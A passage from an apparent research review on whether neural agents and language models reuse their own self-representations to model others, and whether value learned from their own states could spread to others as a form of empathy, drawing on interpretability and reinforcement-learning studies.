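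The correction is to shuffle one model's inputs so that images no longer go with their own captions, and then repeat the whole comparison many times. This shows what score τ a pair of models could reach by luck. The corrected score is

max[(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

which is zero for anything that luck could explain and still 1 for a perfect match.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose consistently with size. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85 after the correction. So nearest neighbours overlap more as models get larger, but Gröger and colleagues found no such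 trend for how far apart the inputs are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, confirm that the growth in shared neighbours remains after correction, while most of the growth in CKA does not. They attribute the conflicting claims about convergence to different standards for what counts as a match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover close neighbours or the whole space.

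Spillover depends on how close the codes for self and other are. If large models don't converge on the same distances between codes, two equally capable models could differ considerably in how far value spreads, and researchers would have to measure each one. Even if models share the same nearest neighbours, the codes for self and other may still be far apart. For example, the closest code to "I am damaged" might be "I am broken" in every model, with "she is damaged" much further away.

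### From languages to self and other

Sharing features between languages is a favourable case for economy. A sentence and its translation mean nearly the same thing, so a model that represents them together loses almost nothing as long as it tracks which language to write in. A model that merged "I am damaged" and "she is damaged" as thoroughly as it merges "small" and "petit" would make more mistakes, because it also has to predict who will stop moving. This problem may explain why the index for Wyrick's networks fell with further training.

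A larger model shares more knowledge across languages. It could plausibly also share more between itself and others when the knowledge applies to everyone, such as what injuries do and how people respond to them. The comparison with languages is weaker for the machinery that a model uses to make its own choices, because translation provides many descriptions of the same facts, while a model's training text contains comparatively little about the model itself.

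Broader generalisation is also compatible with finer distinctions. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model did, and it could still answer each question in the right language. A larger agent might likewise have both a more general "damaged" feature and a more reliable record of who is damaged.

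## What has been measured inside agents and language models

If designers build an agent that predicts others with its own decision-making machinery, its success shows how useful reuse is. The economy argument is that training will lead an agent to reuse its machinery even when it could learn a separate model of others. Only an experiment that leaves both options open can test that, and most experiments on artificial agents don't. In Yoshida and Man's, for example, the designers applied the agent's decoder for its own expressions to its partner.

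### Reuse by design

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that infers another player's goal by finding the goal that would have made its own network choose the same moves. The network computes

(π, V) = f(s, z_self, z_other; θ),

where s is the situation, including which player is about to act, z_self is the agent's own goal, z_other is its guess at the other player's goal, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The outputs are a probability for each possible move, π, and an estimate of how good the situation is, V. At each step of a game, the agent does the following.

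1. It observes the other player's move.
2. It runs the same network from the other player's side. It marks the other player as the one about to act, and swaps the two goals, so that its guess goes where its own goal normally would.
3. It compares the predicted move with the actual one and adjusts the guessed goal to make the actual move more probable. The parameters stay fixed. The agent usually makes ten such adjustments per step.
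4. It runs the network from its own side again, with the improved guess, and chooses its own move.

After each game, reinforcement learning updates the parameters using the agent's own rewards. Modelling the other player takes no extra parameters, and the ownership tag is the input that marks who is about to act. The network could also estimate how good the situation is for the other player, but the agent uses only the predicted move.

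In one game, two players collect coins of three colours, and each player has a colour that the other can't see. Both receive the same reward, which rises with the coins they collect in either player's colour and falls with those in the third. The agent learned to collect more coins in its partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents with no model of their partner collected equal numbers of the two, as did agents with a separate network trained to predict the partner's moves. That network predicted about half of the moves correctly, but the agents didn't learn to use its predictions when choosing coins.

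Raileanu and colleagues also tested a competitive game in which the players needed the same scarce ingredients. The agent that reused its own network won about 75 to 80% of games against each alternative. Its advantage was smaller in a game where one player had to hold a door open for the other. In that game, an agent's own network predicts its partner's behaviour well only after the agent has learned both roles.

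These results probably overstate the benefit of reuse. The agent that reused its own parameters also searched a short list of possible goals, while the separate network had to develop its own representation of the partner. A fairer comparison would give a separate network the same list. The players had also learned the same games, so they were about as similar to each other as they could be. Reuse saved parameters but took more computation, and Raileanu and colleagues report that their agent needed longer to train than the alternatives.

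*Artificial Empathy* describes a system that models agents with different goals. It starts with the parameters of a trained agent and adjusts them to explain another agent's behaviour, with a penalty that grows with the square of each change. This resembles the earlier scheme of a self-model with corrections.

The system receives only a sequence of scenes, with no record of who acted or what they did. For each possible action, it predicts the next scene and estimates how much the unknown agent would value that scene. It converts these values into probabilities, uses them to compute a weighted average of the predicted scenes, and compares the average with the actual next scene.

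In the one experiment, the system started with parameters from an agent that had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. It watched a different agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random, and then had to play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes, it performed far better than a random walk and almost as well as the agent it had watched. So it had adjusted parameters learned for one goal to model an agent with another goal, despite the decoy.

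The experiment didn't include a system that started with random parameters, so it can't show how much the borrowed parameters helped. The researchers also chose a starting agent similar in structure to the agent the system had to model, and they haven't tested how performance changes as the two agents become less alike.

### Predicting oneself and recognising others

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested whether learning to predict itself helps a network judge others. Their experiment draws on attention schema theory, which holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, and that the same model helps people understand what others attend to. In a transformer, attention determines how much each part of the input influences the rest of the computation, so a network can learn to predict its own attention pattern.

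Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of these networks also learned to predict their own attention. The researchers recorded each network's attention patterns, shuffled a copy of each recording, and trained a second group of networks to tell the real recordings from the shuffled ones. The table shows how often the second group was right, where guessing would give 50%.

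| | Recorded network predicts its own attention | Recorded network doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts its own attention | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Judge doesn't | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A judge that learned to predict its own attention gained about ten percentage points in accuracy when the recorded network had also learned to predict its own, but less than two when it hadn't. The self-predicting networks were no better at classifying pictures or at learning a second set of pictures, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from a better network overall.

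However, the researchers froze everything except the final layers before they trained the judges. The judges had to rely on the layers already learned, so the experiment shows that those layers were useful, but not that a network able to retrain them would have reused them. The layers that output the self-prediction also don't feed into the final judgement, so any benefit must come from earlier layers that training for self-prediction had changed, or from other differences between the two network designs.

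Self-prediction had a larger effect when the network being judged had it, raising the judges' accuracy by 18 to 26 points. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict itself makes a network simpler and more regular, and so easier for others to predict. The design may also have contributed, because the networks with self-prediction had an extra component that switched off parts of their attention, and the recordings included the resulting gaps. These gaps could have made the real patterns easier to tell from shuffled ones even if self-prediction had no effect.

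In a second task, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels in the same turn. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks predicted their own attention, 1.91 when one did, and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without self-prediction learned to colour more pixels per turn, while its partner continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues take this as further evidence that self-prediction mainly makes a network easier to predict.

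If self-prediction makes an agent more regular, the effect on the economy argument is mixed. Any observer can describe a more regular agent more briefly, whether the observer reuses its self-model or learns a separate one. Self-prediction could therefore make separate models of others simpler too.

In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for similar codes in two networks that they had trained separately, with no shared parameters. One network recognises actions in videos and the other controls a simulated robot arm. They fitted a linear map from each network's codes to a common space. In more than 60% of cases, the code for watching an action was closest to the code for performing the same action. The match developed early in training and was closer for actions that the networks recognised or performed successfully.

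So the codes for watching and doing had a similar structure before anyone trained them to match. But this doesn't make them a shared part, because without the fitted maps there is no reason to expect a value function trained on one network's codes to respond sensibly to the other's. Part of the match may also come from language. The robot controller receives a written instruction, such as to take a steak off a grill, and the researchers fine-tuned the video network on clips paired with the same kind of instruction.

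The researchers also trained the two networks together and rewarded them for giving matching actions similar codes. Recognition accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the robot's success rate from 85.3% to 88.8%. A single network that had to both watch and act might therefore benefit from a common code, but it would have to discover that code without the researchers' help.

### How language models keep track of beliefs

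During training, a language model can learn to represent itself and other people with the same parts or with separate ones. Its designers don't choose between these, so researchers can look inside the model to see which it learned.

Three of the researchers behind the robot study had earlier looked for beliefs in language models. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, stories about people who may or may not know something. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. Each version was followed by a statement about what the pitcher contained. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to determine whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed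 it.

Many attention heads contained enough information to determine whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Some heads carried both kinds of information in different directions, so a probe could also detect whether Noor's belief matched the facts.

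Zhu and colleagues interpret the information about what is true as the model's own belief. This goes beyond their evidence, because they labeled that information from the viewpoint of an all-knowing observer of the story. A model could represent what is in the pitcher without representing itself as believing anything about it. The results from these heads therefore show that a model can represent facts and a character's beliefs together, but not that it uses a self-model to infer those beliefs.

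Mistral's mistakes look more like reuse. It answered correctly in 95% of cases when the character had seen the change, but in only 33% when she hadn't. It usually answered as if the character knew what a reader of the story would know. An agent that applied its own view to everyone without correction would make this mistake, but so would a model that tended to answer with the facts of the story.

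Zhu and colleagues also strengthened the direction for a statement that the character believes but that isn't true. Mistral's accuracy rose to 66% when the character hadn't seen the change, and fell to 85% when she had. So the direction affected the model's answers but didn't always improve its grasp of the stories. With the same method, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. It got both versions right for 38% of the stories, up from 37%.

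*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how larger models that do well on such questions answer them. The paper studies Llama-3-70B and two other models, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains. It answers in four stages.

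1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it uses the labels for Carla and her container to find the label of the matching drink, which is "second".
4. It uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this account by replacing part of the model's internal activity with activity from another story, in which the answer was the first drink, tea. When they replaced activity in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, because it had received the label for "first" and used it to look up the drink. When they replaced activity after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the copied activity already contained the retrieved word.

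If the story mentions that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another label for that relationship. When a question is about Bob's beliefs, the model uses this label to retrieve information about Carla's actions.

The model answers questions about beliefs by using order labels to track which character goes with which container and drink, and it uses the same machinery for both characters. Prakash and colleagues connect this to variable binding, a general ability to link things with their properties, which a model also needs for stories about objects. None of the four stages involves the model's own beliefs or choices. Variable binding is therefore a serious alternative to reuse of a self-model, since a predictor may save even more by reusing machinery it already needs for objects than by adapting its self-model.

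The evidence is limited because, in the main stories, a character either knows what is in a container or has no idea, which is easier to track than a false belief. The researchers also analysed only the stories the model got right. They report finding the same mechanism in BigToM, the collection of stories that includes Noor's. But tracking beliefs about the contents of a cup doesn't require much knowledge of how minds work, so a model might need different machinery to predict what a frightened or indecisive person will do.

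The stories Prakash and colleagues used also describe only other people. Researchers could make the assistant one of the two characters and see whether the model gives it the same kind of label. If it does, the model would represent the assistant's beliefs the way it represents other people's, at least for this task.

### Whose emotion a feature represents

The argument that value spreads from self to others depends more on emotions than on beliefs about milk. Sofroniew and colleagues found their emotion directions using stories about fictional characters, so they had to check whether the same directions apply to the user and the assistant. They wrote messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from someone nervous about AI. They measured activity at the end of the user's message and at the colon just before the assistant's reply.

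The direction for "loving" became more active at the colon in all these cases, whatever the user had expressed. Across the emotions, activity at the colon correlated with activity during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The same directions therefore usually describe the user's emotions during the user's turn and the assistant's during the assistant's turn, so an emotion's place in the conversation partly marks whose it is.

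When one speaker describes several people, place alone doesn't distinguish them. The researchers wrote 16 passages that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both again. At the second mention of each person, the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the model's later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when that person was mentioned again, much as Prakash and colleagues found with beliefs.

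It isn't always clear whose emotion, if anyone's, some activity represents. In one message, a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The direction for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000. This happened during the user's message, although the user wasn't frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity as the model's assessment of the situation. A feature that represents danger without specifying who is afraid would be shared in a strong sense, but it would not be a self-model applied to the user.

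The researchers also looked for a representation that follows a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues to choose among 15 emotions. Its accuracy on new examples ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But when they applied the classifier to ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. If the model does keep a lasting record of each person's emotional state, that record may be in a form that simple probes can't detect.

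Sofroniew and colleagues varied two speakers' emotions independently in dialogues, and report distinct representations for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other speaker. These representations don't necessarily separate self from other. If one tracks whoever is speaking, it will apply to the user in one turn and to the assistant in the next, whereas a representation of the self would always apply to the assistant.

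Shared words may explain part of what these directions have in common. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) identified the emotions in stories using static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough, even for new topics and when the writer had avoided naming the emotion. A story about a desperate man might never use the word "desperate" but say that he has lost his job and faces arrest, and words like these often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. The original stories aren't public, so the study used new ones and tested the method rather than Claude's responses to the same text.

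This weakens the evidence that an emotion direction represents the same concept no matter who feels the emotion. "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" could activate the same direction mainly because both contain "hurt". But static word vectors can hardly explain why a higher dose of Tylenol increases activity along the "terrified" direction, or why strengthening some directions changes the model's choices. *World Properties without World Models* also found that directions taken from stories identify emotions better than the vectors for the emotion words alone.

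Researchers can also measure the distance between a model's representations of itself and of others. Self-other overlap fine-tuning, introduced by Carauleanu and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to reduce this distance. The distance before training is hard to interpret without a comparison, because changing "I" to "she" will always change a model's internal activity somewhat. A good comparison would be the distance between the model's representations of two other people. If its representation of itself is no further from those two than they are from each other, the model probably treats itself as one more person. *Artificial Empathy* also notes that the method works only if researchers have correctly identified which activity represents the self and which represents others.

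Even complete overlap between the features a language model uses for itself and for others wouldn't show that it had reused its machinery for itself to model others. The model learns about people before it learns to speak as the assistant, so the features it uses for the assistant's emotions may well be features for people in general. Researchers could determine the direction of reuse by examining copies of the model saved at different points in training.

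### Disabling self-prediction

The most direct test of reuse is to disable the parts an agent uses to predict itself and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting others. Similar codes don't prove reuse, because separate machinery can produce them, as in the robot study. Wyrick traced connections from shared units to the choice to help, but didn't switch those units off. Farrell and colleagues came closer to this test by comparing networks with and without self-prediction, although they froze most of the network before it learned to judge others.

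A full test would leave all the parameters free during training and then proceed as follows.

1. Train the agent to predict its own actions, its neighbour's actions, and comparable events that involve no agent, such as where a rolling ball will stop.
2. Find the parts it needs to predict itself, for example with the masks that Csordás and colleagues used on addition.
3. Disable those parts and measure how much the error rises on each of the three tasks, in bits per observation.

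The ball is there because disabling any part of a network may impair its vision or memory, which would make all its predictions worse. One measure of sharing that allows for this is

shared fraction = (Δ_other − Δ_ball) / (Δ_self − Δ_ball),

where each Δ is the rise in error on that task. Suppose the error rises by 0.5 bits for the agent itself, 0.4 for the neighbour and 0.1 for the ball. The shared fraction is then 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. If the neighbour's error rises by only 0.1 bits, the fraction is zero, which suggests that the agent has separate machinery for others. The three tasks should be about equally difficult before the researchers disable anything, or the rises won't be comparable.

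A high shared fraction would show that the agent uses the same parts for itself and its neighbour, but not that those parts began as a self-model, because a general model of agents would give the same result. To separate the two, researchers could disable parts that the agent needs to choose its own actions. If the agent uses those parts to simulate its neighbour, its predictions of the neighbour should get worse. If it has a general model of agents that it doesn't use to choose its actions, it could act badly and still predict its neighbour well.

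Changing the machinery, as in the earlier test with a plant that slows the agent, would be more informative than disabling it. Researchers could train the agent to prefer a different food and then ask it to predict what a neighbour will eat. If it predicts others by running its own decision process, its predictions should shift towards the new food. Damage can worsen a network's predictions for many reasons, but this shift would be hard to explain unless the agent reuses that process. The test would also show whether the agent adjusts for differences between itself and its neighbour, because an agent that keeps a separate record of its neighbour's preferences should keep predicting the old food.

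A low shared fraction would be harder to interpret. Csordás and colleagues found signs that a network can contain several subnetworks that each perform the same task. An agent might normally use one of them to predict both itself and its neighbour, then switch to another for the neighbour if the first stops working. Researchers could check for this with a method Prakash and colleagues used, replacing the activity in the self-prediction parts with activity from a different situation. If the agent uses those parts for its neighbour, it should then predict what the neighbour would do in the other situation.

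Researchers could run the test in a language model by asking it which of two activities the assistant would choose, which a described person would choose, and, as a control, which takes longer. All three questions have the same form of answer, so disabling a part that only helps the model produce an answer should affect all three about equally. The described people should range from very similar to the assistant to very different from it. If the model adapts a self-model to predict others, disabling the self-model should impair its predictions most for people who resemble the assistant. If it has one general model of people, the impairment should be about the same for everyone.

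The test should also measure reasoning and preferences separately, because an agent may share machinery for one but not the other. An average over both could be 50% when the shared fraction is close to 100% for reasoning and zero for preferences, and preferences matter most for whether value spreads.

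## How value learned from one's own states could spread to others

Even if the agent in the field of scattered food uses one "damaged" feature for both itself and its neighbour, something still has to turn that feature into a motive. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that this can happen by mistake, because of how an agent has to learn what is good for it.

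At every step, the agent has a code of perhaps several thousand numbers for its situation but receives only one number as its reward, so it gets very little information about value. Millidge describes this as a translation problem. The agent fits its value function to the states it has experienced, much as in ordinary supervised learning, then uses it to estimate the value of other states, including those it imagines when planning.

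Then the neighbour has its first accident. The code for this event is similar to the code for the agent's own accidents, because in both something is immobilised and its energy is falling. If the function is smooth, so that small changes in the code cause only small changes in the output, it will return a low value for the neighbour's accident too. The agent has never lost reward through its neighbour's injuries, and this mistake will occur even if its reward is purely selfish.

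A simple case shows how the size of the mistake depends on the distance between the codes. Let the value function be V(z) = w · z, with all the weights w starting at zero, and let every code have length 1. If the agent learns only that its own damage is worth −1, gradient descent moves the weights along the code for that state, and the neighbour's damage gets the value

V(theirs) = −cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two codes. If each code has ten equally active features and they have nine in common, the neighbour's damage is worth −0.9. With five in common it is worth −0.5, and if the codes are at right angles it is worth nothing.

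### What Millidge predicts

Millidge expects spillover to vary by degree and to be stronger towards agents more similar to the one doing the valuing. He also expects it to depend on how the world model and the value function are trained. The world model has to capture what different agents' situations have in common, and the value function has to generalise across them.

Similarity here means similarity between codes, which need not follow from similar bodies. Millidge thinks that training on human text could bring an AI's codes for human experiences closer to the codes for its own, while running in a data centre without a body could push them apart. Replying to a commenter, he adds that the AI must represent itself as something like humans as well as model them well, and that this depends partly on how its training data portray AIs. He suggests that researchers could measure spillover by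 presenting test situations during training, and might edit the latent space so that it reaches particular beings.

AIXI has exact access to the value of every state, so it has nothing to generalise and would show no spillover. Few agents have such access, even when their designers know the reward function. Yoshida and Man's reward is a fixed formula, so a planner that had the formula could calculate the reward for any energy level it imagined, and the neighbour's energy wouldn't affect the result. But the planner could look only a limited number of steps ahead. It would need a learned estimate of the rewards after that, and spillover could enter through the estimate.

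### A two-feature example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a code has only two features, "pain" and "mine", each of which is 0 or 1. The true value is −1 when both are 1 and zero otherwise. A linear readout can add up the effects of the two features but can't make one depend on the other. Fitted to all four cases equally by least squares, it comes out as

V = 0.25 − 0.5 × pain − 0.5 × mine.

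The third column shows the values this gives, and the fourth shows the values when the readout also has a feature for "pain and mine". The last two columns are for readouts that started with all weights at zero and learned only from the agent's own states.

| Situation | True value | Two features, all cases | Three features, all cases | Two features, own cases only | Three features, own cases only |
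|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −1 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Another's pain | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Self, no pain | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, no pain | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two features, the readout assigns another's pain a third of the negative value it assigns the agent's own. The effect on choices could be larger than that suggests, because choices depend on differences between values, and ending the pain raises the value by 0.5 no matter who is in pain. The ownership tag is an input to the readout, but its only effect is to lower the value of all the agent's own states by the same amount.

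The third feature removes the error completely, although the two kinds of pain still share the "pain" feature. A single ReLU neuron can compute it as max(0, pain + mine − 1). Spillover therefore depends on what the readout can express as well as on what the codes share. A capable world model may well include the combined feature anyway, because the agent needs it to predict that its own injuries will stop it moving but its neighbour's won't. This is one reason value might spread less widely in larger models, even if their concepts are more general.

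But a more expressive readout isn't enough if the agent has never experienced others' pain. "Pain" and "pain and mine" have then always occurred together, so gradient descent splits the negative value equally between them, and the agent values another's pain at −0.5. This case, which arises at the neighbour's first accident, is the closest to the situation Millidge describes. Byrnes accepts that such a mistake can happen but expects learning to correct it quickly.

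A commenter in *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a thread under Byrnes's essay, proposes a weaker version of Millidge's claim, in which a learned reward model automatically gives an agent only the potential for empathy. The example fits this version better, because producing the −0.5 takes no special machinery but nothing in the example makes that value persist.

### From a number to a motive

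A value of −0.5 for the neighbour's pain matters only if the agent's choices depend on it. In many reinforcement learning systems they do so through the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(z′) − V(z),

which compares the reward r and the value of the new situation z′ with the value of the old situation z. Training makes an action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

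Suppose helping the neighbour ends the neighbour's pain but reduces the agent's reward by 0.3. With the two-feature readout fitted to all cases and γ = 0.9, δ = −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.175. Training therefore strengthens helping, even though helping only reduces the agent's reward. With accurate values, δ would be −0.3 and the agent would learn not to help.

The network could also have a separate part that predicts the next reward, just as other parts predict the weather. Its predictions could contain the same mistake about the neighbour's pain without affecting any action. The commenter's objection to Millidge's term "learnt reward model" rests on this difference, but it doesn't apply if a planner uses the reward predictor to compare actions, which is roughly how Millidge describes the brain. Whether choices depend on the estimate therefore matters more than whether it covers the next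 step or the distant future.

An agent can also know what another values without valuing the same thing. EMOTE, a system by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, uses the learning agent's own action values to model another agent's, then infers from the modeled values what the other agent is rewarded for. If one agent is attracted to green balls, the system can treat another's attraction to red balls as analogous. The inferred reward is information about the other agent, equally useful for helping it get the red balls and for getting to them first.

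Even when the value does steer the agent, it may not steer it towards helping. In the example above, the agent could turn away from its neighbour. If its code then registers no pain, and turning away carries no penalty, δ is 0.475, much more than for helping. One commenter on Millidge's essay says that thinking about how hamburgers are made might put him off eating them, but he likes burgers, so he doesn't think about it. A commenter in *I expected quite different argument for empathy* observes that ignoring someone's feelings has almost no consequences if that person has no power. An agent that needs to keep predicting its neighbour can't look away for long, so the pressure to predict others may limit this avoidance. It would also help if the world model kept track of the neighbour's pain when the neighbour was out of sight.

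Value can also spread in a form that creates conflict. The commenter who expected an agent's model of other people's values to leak into its own gives the example of someone who likes chocolate. The agent will probably want to eat chocolate too, but it won't necessarily want the other person to have any. Two agents that acquire each other's appetites in this way will compete harder for the same food. Value that spreads from pain is more promising for cooperation, because both agents want pain to end and one can usually avoid it without making the other suffer.

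### Bostock's shared memory address

Bostock's *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes a different route. It starts with a simple animal that predicts what will happen in the next five seconds. If it predicts something that would make it flee, it flees now. More complex animals predict their own next action and perform it because they predicted it. Reinforcement trains these "predictions" by treating them as correct whenever they lead to something good.

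Apes then evolved circuits for predicting one another, and Bostock suggests that humans came to use the same circuits to predict themselves. On this account, when an ape predicts that its companion Thag will be happy, it stores the prediction at the same "memory address" it uses for predictions about its own emotions. Another circuit reads that address and produces whatever emotion it finds there, so the ape becomes happy too, unless a flag marks the prediction as being about somebody else.

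In Millidge's account, the value function receives two slightly different codes and does not separate them. In Bostock's, the circuit that reads the address has no information about whose emotion it is reading unless the flag supplies it, so emotions are shared by default and the flag can block the sharing. One flag could block every emotion, whereas the readout in the two-feature example would need a separate combined feature for each state, such as pain or hunger. A learning system that found the flag could therefore lose all its spillover at once. But the flag could also block a prediction for enemies and not for friends, which is the pattern Bostock set out to explain.

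Bostock's mechanism also spreads the emotion itself, before anything evaluates it. The mechanism resembles a second brain circuit that Millidge describes, which is separate from the value function and predicts bodily reactions such as flinching. If this circuit detects enough features of pain in the brain's representation of another's injury, it prepares the animal's own body for pain, but this reaction doesn't yet give the animal a reason to help.

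Bostock presents much of this as speculation and points out some problems. Sharing a feeling seems automatic, while working out what someone else feels seems to take deliberate effort, which is odd if the sharing depends on working it out first. It is also unclear whether circuits trained by reinforcement would respond to a self-model at all. Bostock sketches a more formal version, a market of many small competing predictors, and doubts that it would obviously develop empathy by default. The proposed reason the arrangement lasted in humans is that it helped them cooperate, but a network's training may not reward cooperation.

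Language models offer some evidence about whether different speakers' emotions are represented along the same directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets had almost the same internal arrangement, with similar emotions close together and opposite ones far apart, but each emotion's direction in one set was nearly at right angles to its direction in the other. By the cosine rule, a linear value readout that had learned only from the current speaker's emotions would pick up almost nothing from the other speaker's.

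So the model appears to represent emotions with two sets of directions, one for the current speaker and one for the other party, regardless of whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The directions derived from third-person stories were closer to the current speaker's set. A value learned from the assistant's own emotions while it is speaking might therefore spread more readily to a character in a story than to the user it is talking to. No one has tested this, and a nonlinear readout could behave differently.

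### A predictor with no value function

After pretraining alone, a language model has learned only to predict text. It has no rewards from its own experience and no separate value function, so Millidge's mechanism has no learned value to spread to others. The model does have a great deal of information about what is good or bad for people.

The main axis along which Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 emotion directions differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models and found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Both models had been further trained to follow instructions, but Sofroniew and colleagues think such directions come largely from pretraining.

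A valence axis of this kind isn't a value function. Sofroniew and colleagues expected to find such an axis, since even simple word embeddings might contain something similar. Its location also varies between models. In one of the models that van der Ben and colleagues examined, the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and was close to zero by layer 18 for one set of stories. In the other model, it appeared only in the second half of the network. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that strengthening a valence direction made most neutral prompts come out positive, so a model can use the information. But using it doesn't require being in a positive state, since a novelist can use such information to write a cheerful scene without becoming more cheerful.

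There is an argument that pretraining creates values anyway. *LC-ERD* (2026) points out that a language model turns its raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities by the same formula that some reinforcement learning systems use to turn the values of actions into choices:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′).

Here, s is the text so far, a is a possible next token, and the sum is over every token a′. The paper concludes that the raw scores are action values and that pretraining implicitly builds a reward function that reflects the logical consistency of the text.

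However, the formula leaves out what matters most for valence, which is how good one situation is compared with another. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. With two possible tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. But the value of the situation, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, rises from about 2.3 to about 102.3. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes for this reason that a model's scores have to be accurate only about the relative merits of actions, while the implied value of the situation "can be arbitrarily inaccurate". The constant can also differ from one situation to the next, which changes the reward that *LC-ERD* would recover for each step. Pretraining can therefore determine which word should follow "I am hurt"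 without determining whether being hurt is worse than being well.

Pretraining also gives the model no use for such a judgement. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the prediction of each token as a complete episode of reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on the text so far and the token chosen. The next passage in the training data is the same whatever the model predicts, so its predictions can't lead it to a better situation.

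Valence in the steering sense can still appear when someone uses the predictor to write. If a model continues a desperate man's diary, it has to produce what he would do, and his desperation affects the result. The evaluation that steers behaviour belongs to whichever character the model is writing. In Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison, the model before post-training already had much the same preferences among activities as the finished assistant, except that the assistant liked harmful tasks less. The earlier model's preferences are predictions of what such an assistant would choose. Any concern for others in them could have come directly from people's concern for one another in the training text, without spreading from the model's own states.

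This makes it hard to detect valence by asking. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a study in which Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, as if each model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were reasonably consistent, and in 12 of the models simple probes predicted them from internal activity with 82.9% accuracy. Williams argues that such evidence doesn't adequately separate valence from related things such as preferences, judgements of value, and role-play. A model could answer by judging which conversation would be more pleasant for anybody. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) sets a higher standard, and objects that Claude's emotion representations alter its output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals.

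### Where value could enter later

Further training usually begins with examples of good answers. The model still predicts text, but now it mostly predicts what one character, the assistant, would write. The assistant's likes and dislikes therefore influence nearly everything the model writes. Valence in the weak sense could become attached to the assistant at this stage.

Reinforcement learning changes more, because the model's own output now determines what comes next and what reward follows, so estimating how well things are going becomes useful. Some training methods fit a separate value network to make this estimate and discard it afterwards. Any spillover in that network would survive only as habits in the model it helped to train. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training as a whole made directions such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active just before the assistant's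 reply, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The shift was similar for neutral and distressing prompts, which looks more like a change in the character's general manner than newly learned values for particular situations.

The model itself may also learn something like a value function. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes on a model's internal activity to estimate the probability that its answer would be correct. The probes needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, they switched off the top 1% of neurons in one early layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, compared with 74.6% when they switched off random neurons. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where they tested it.

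This suggests that the model's reasoning depends on these neurons, although Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they selected may just be unusually active. The value also concerns only the model's own success. Researchers could give the model a student's half-finished solution and check whether the same neurons track the student's chances. If so, the model would be using the same neurons to estimate its own success and the student's, but showing that it preferred the student to succeed would take a further test.

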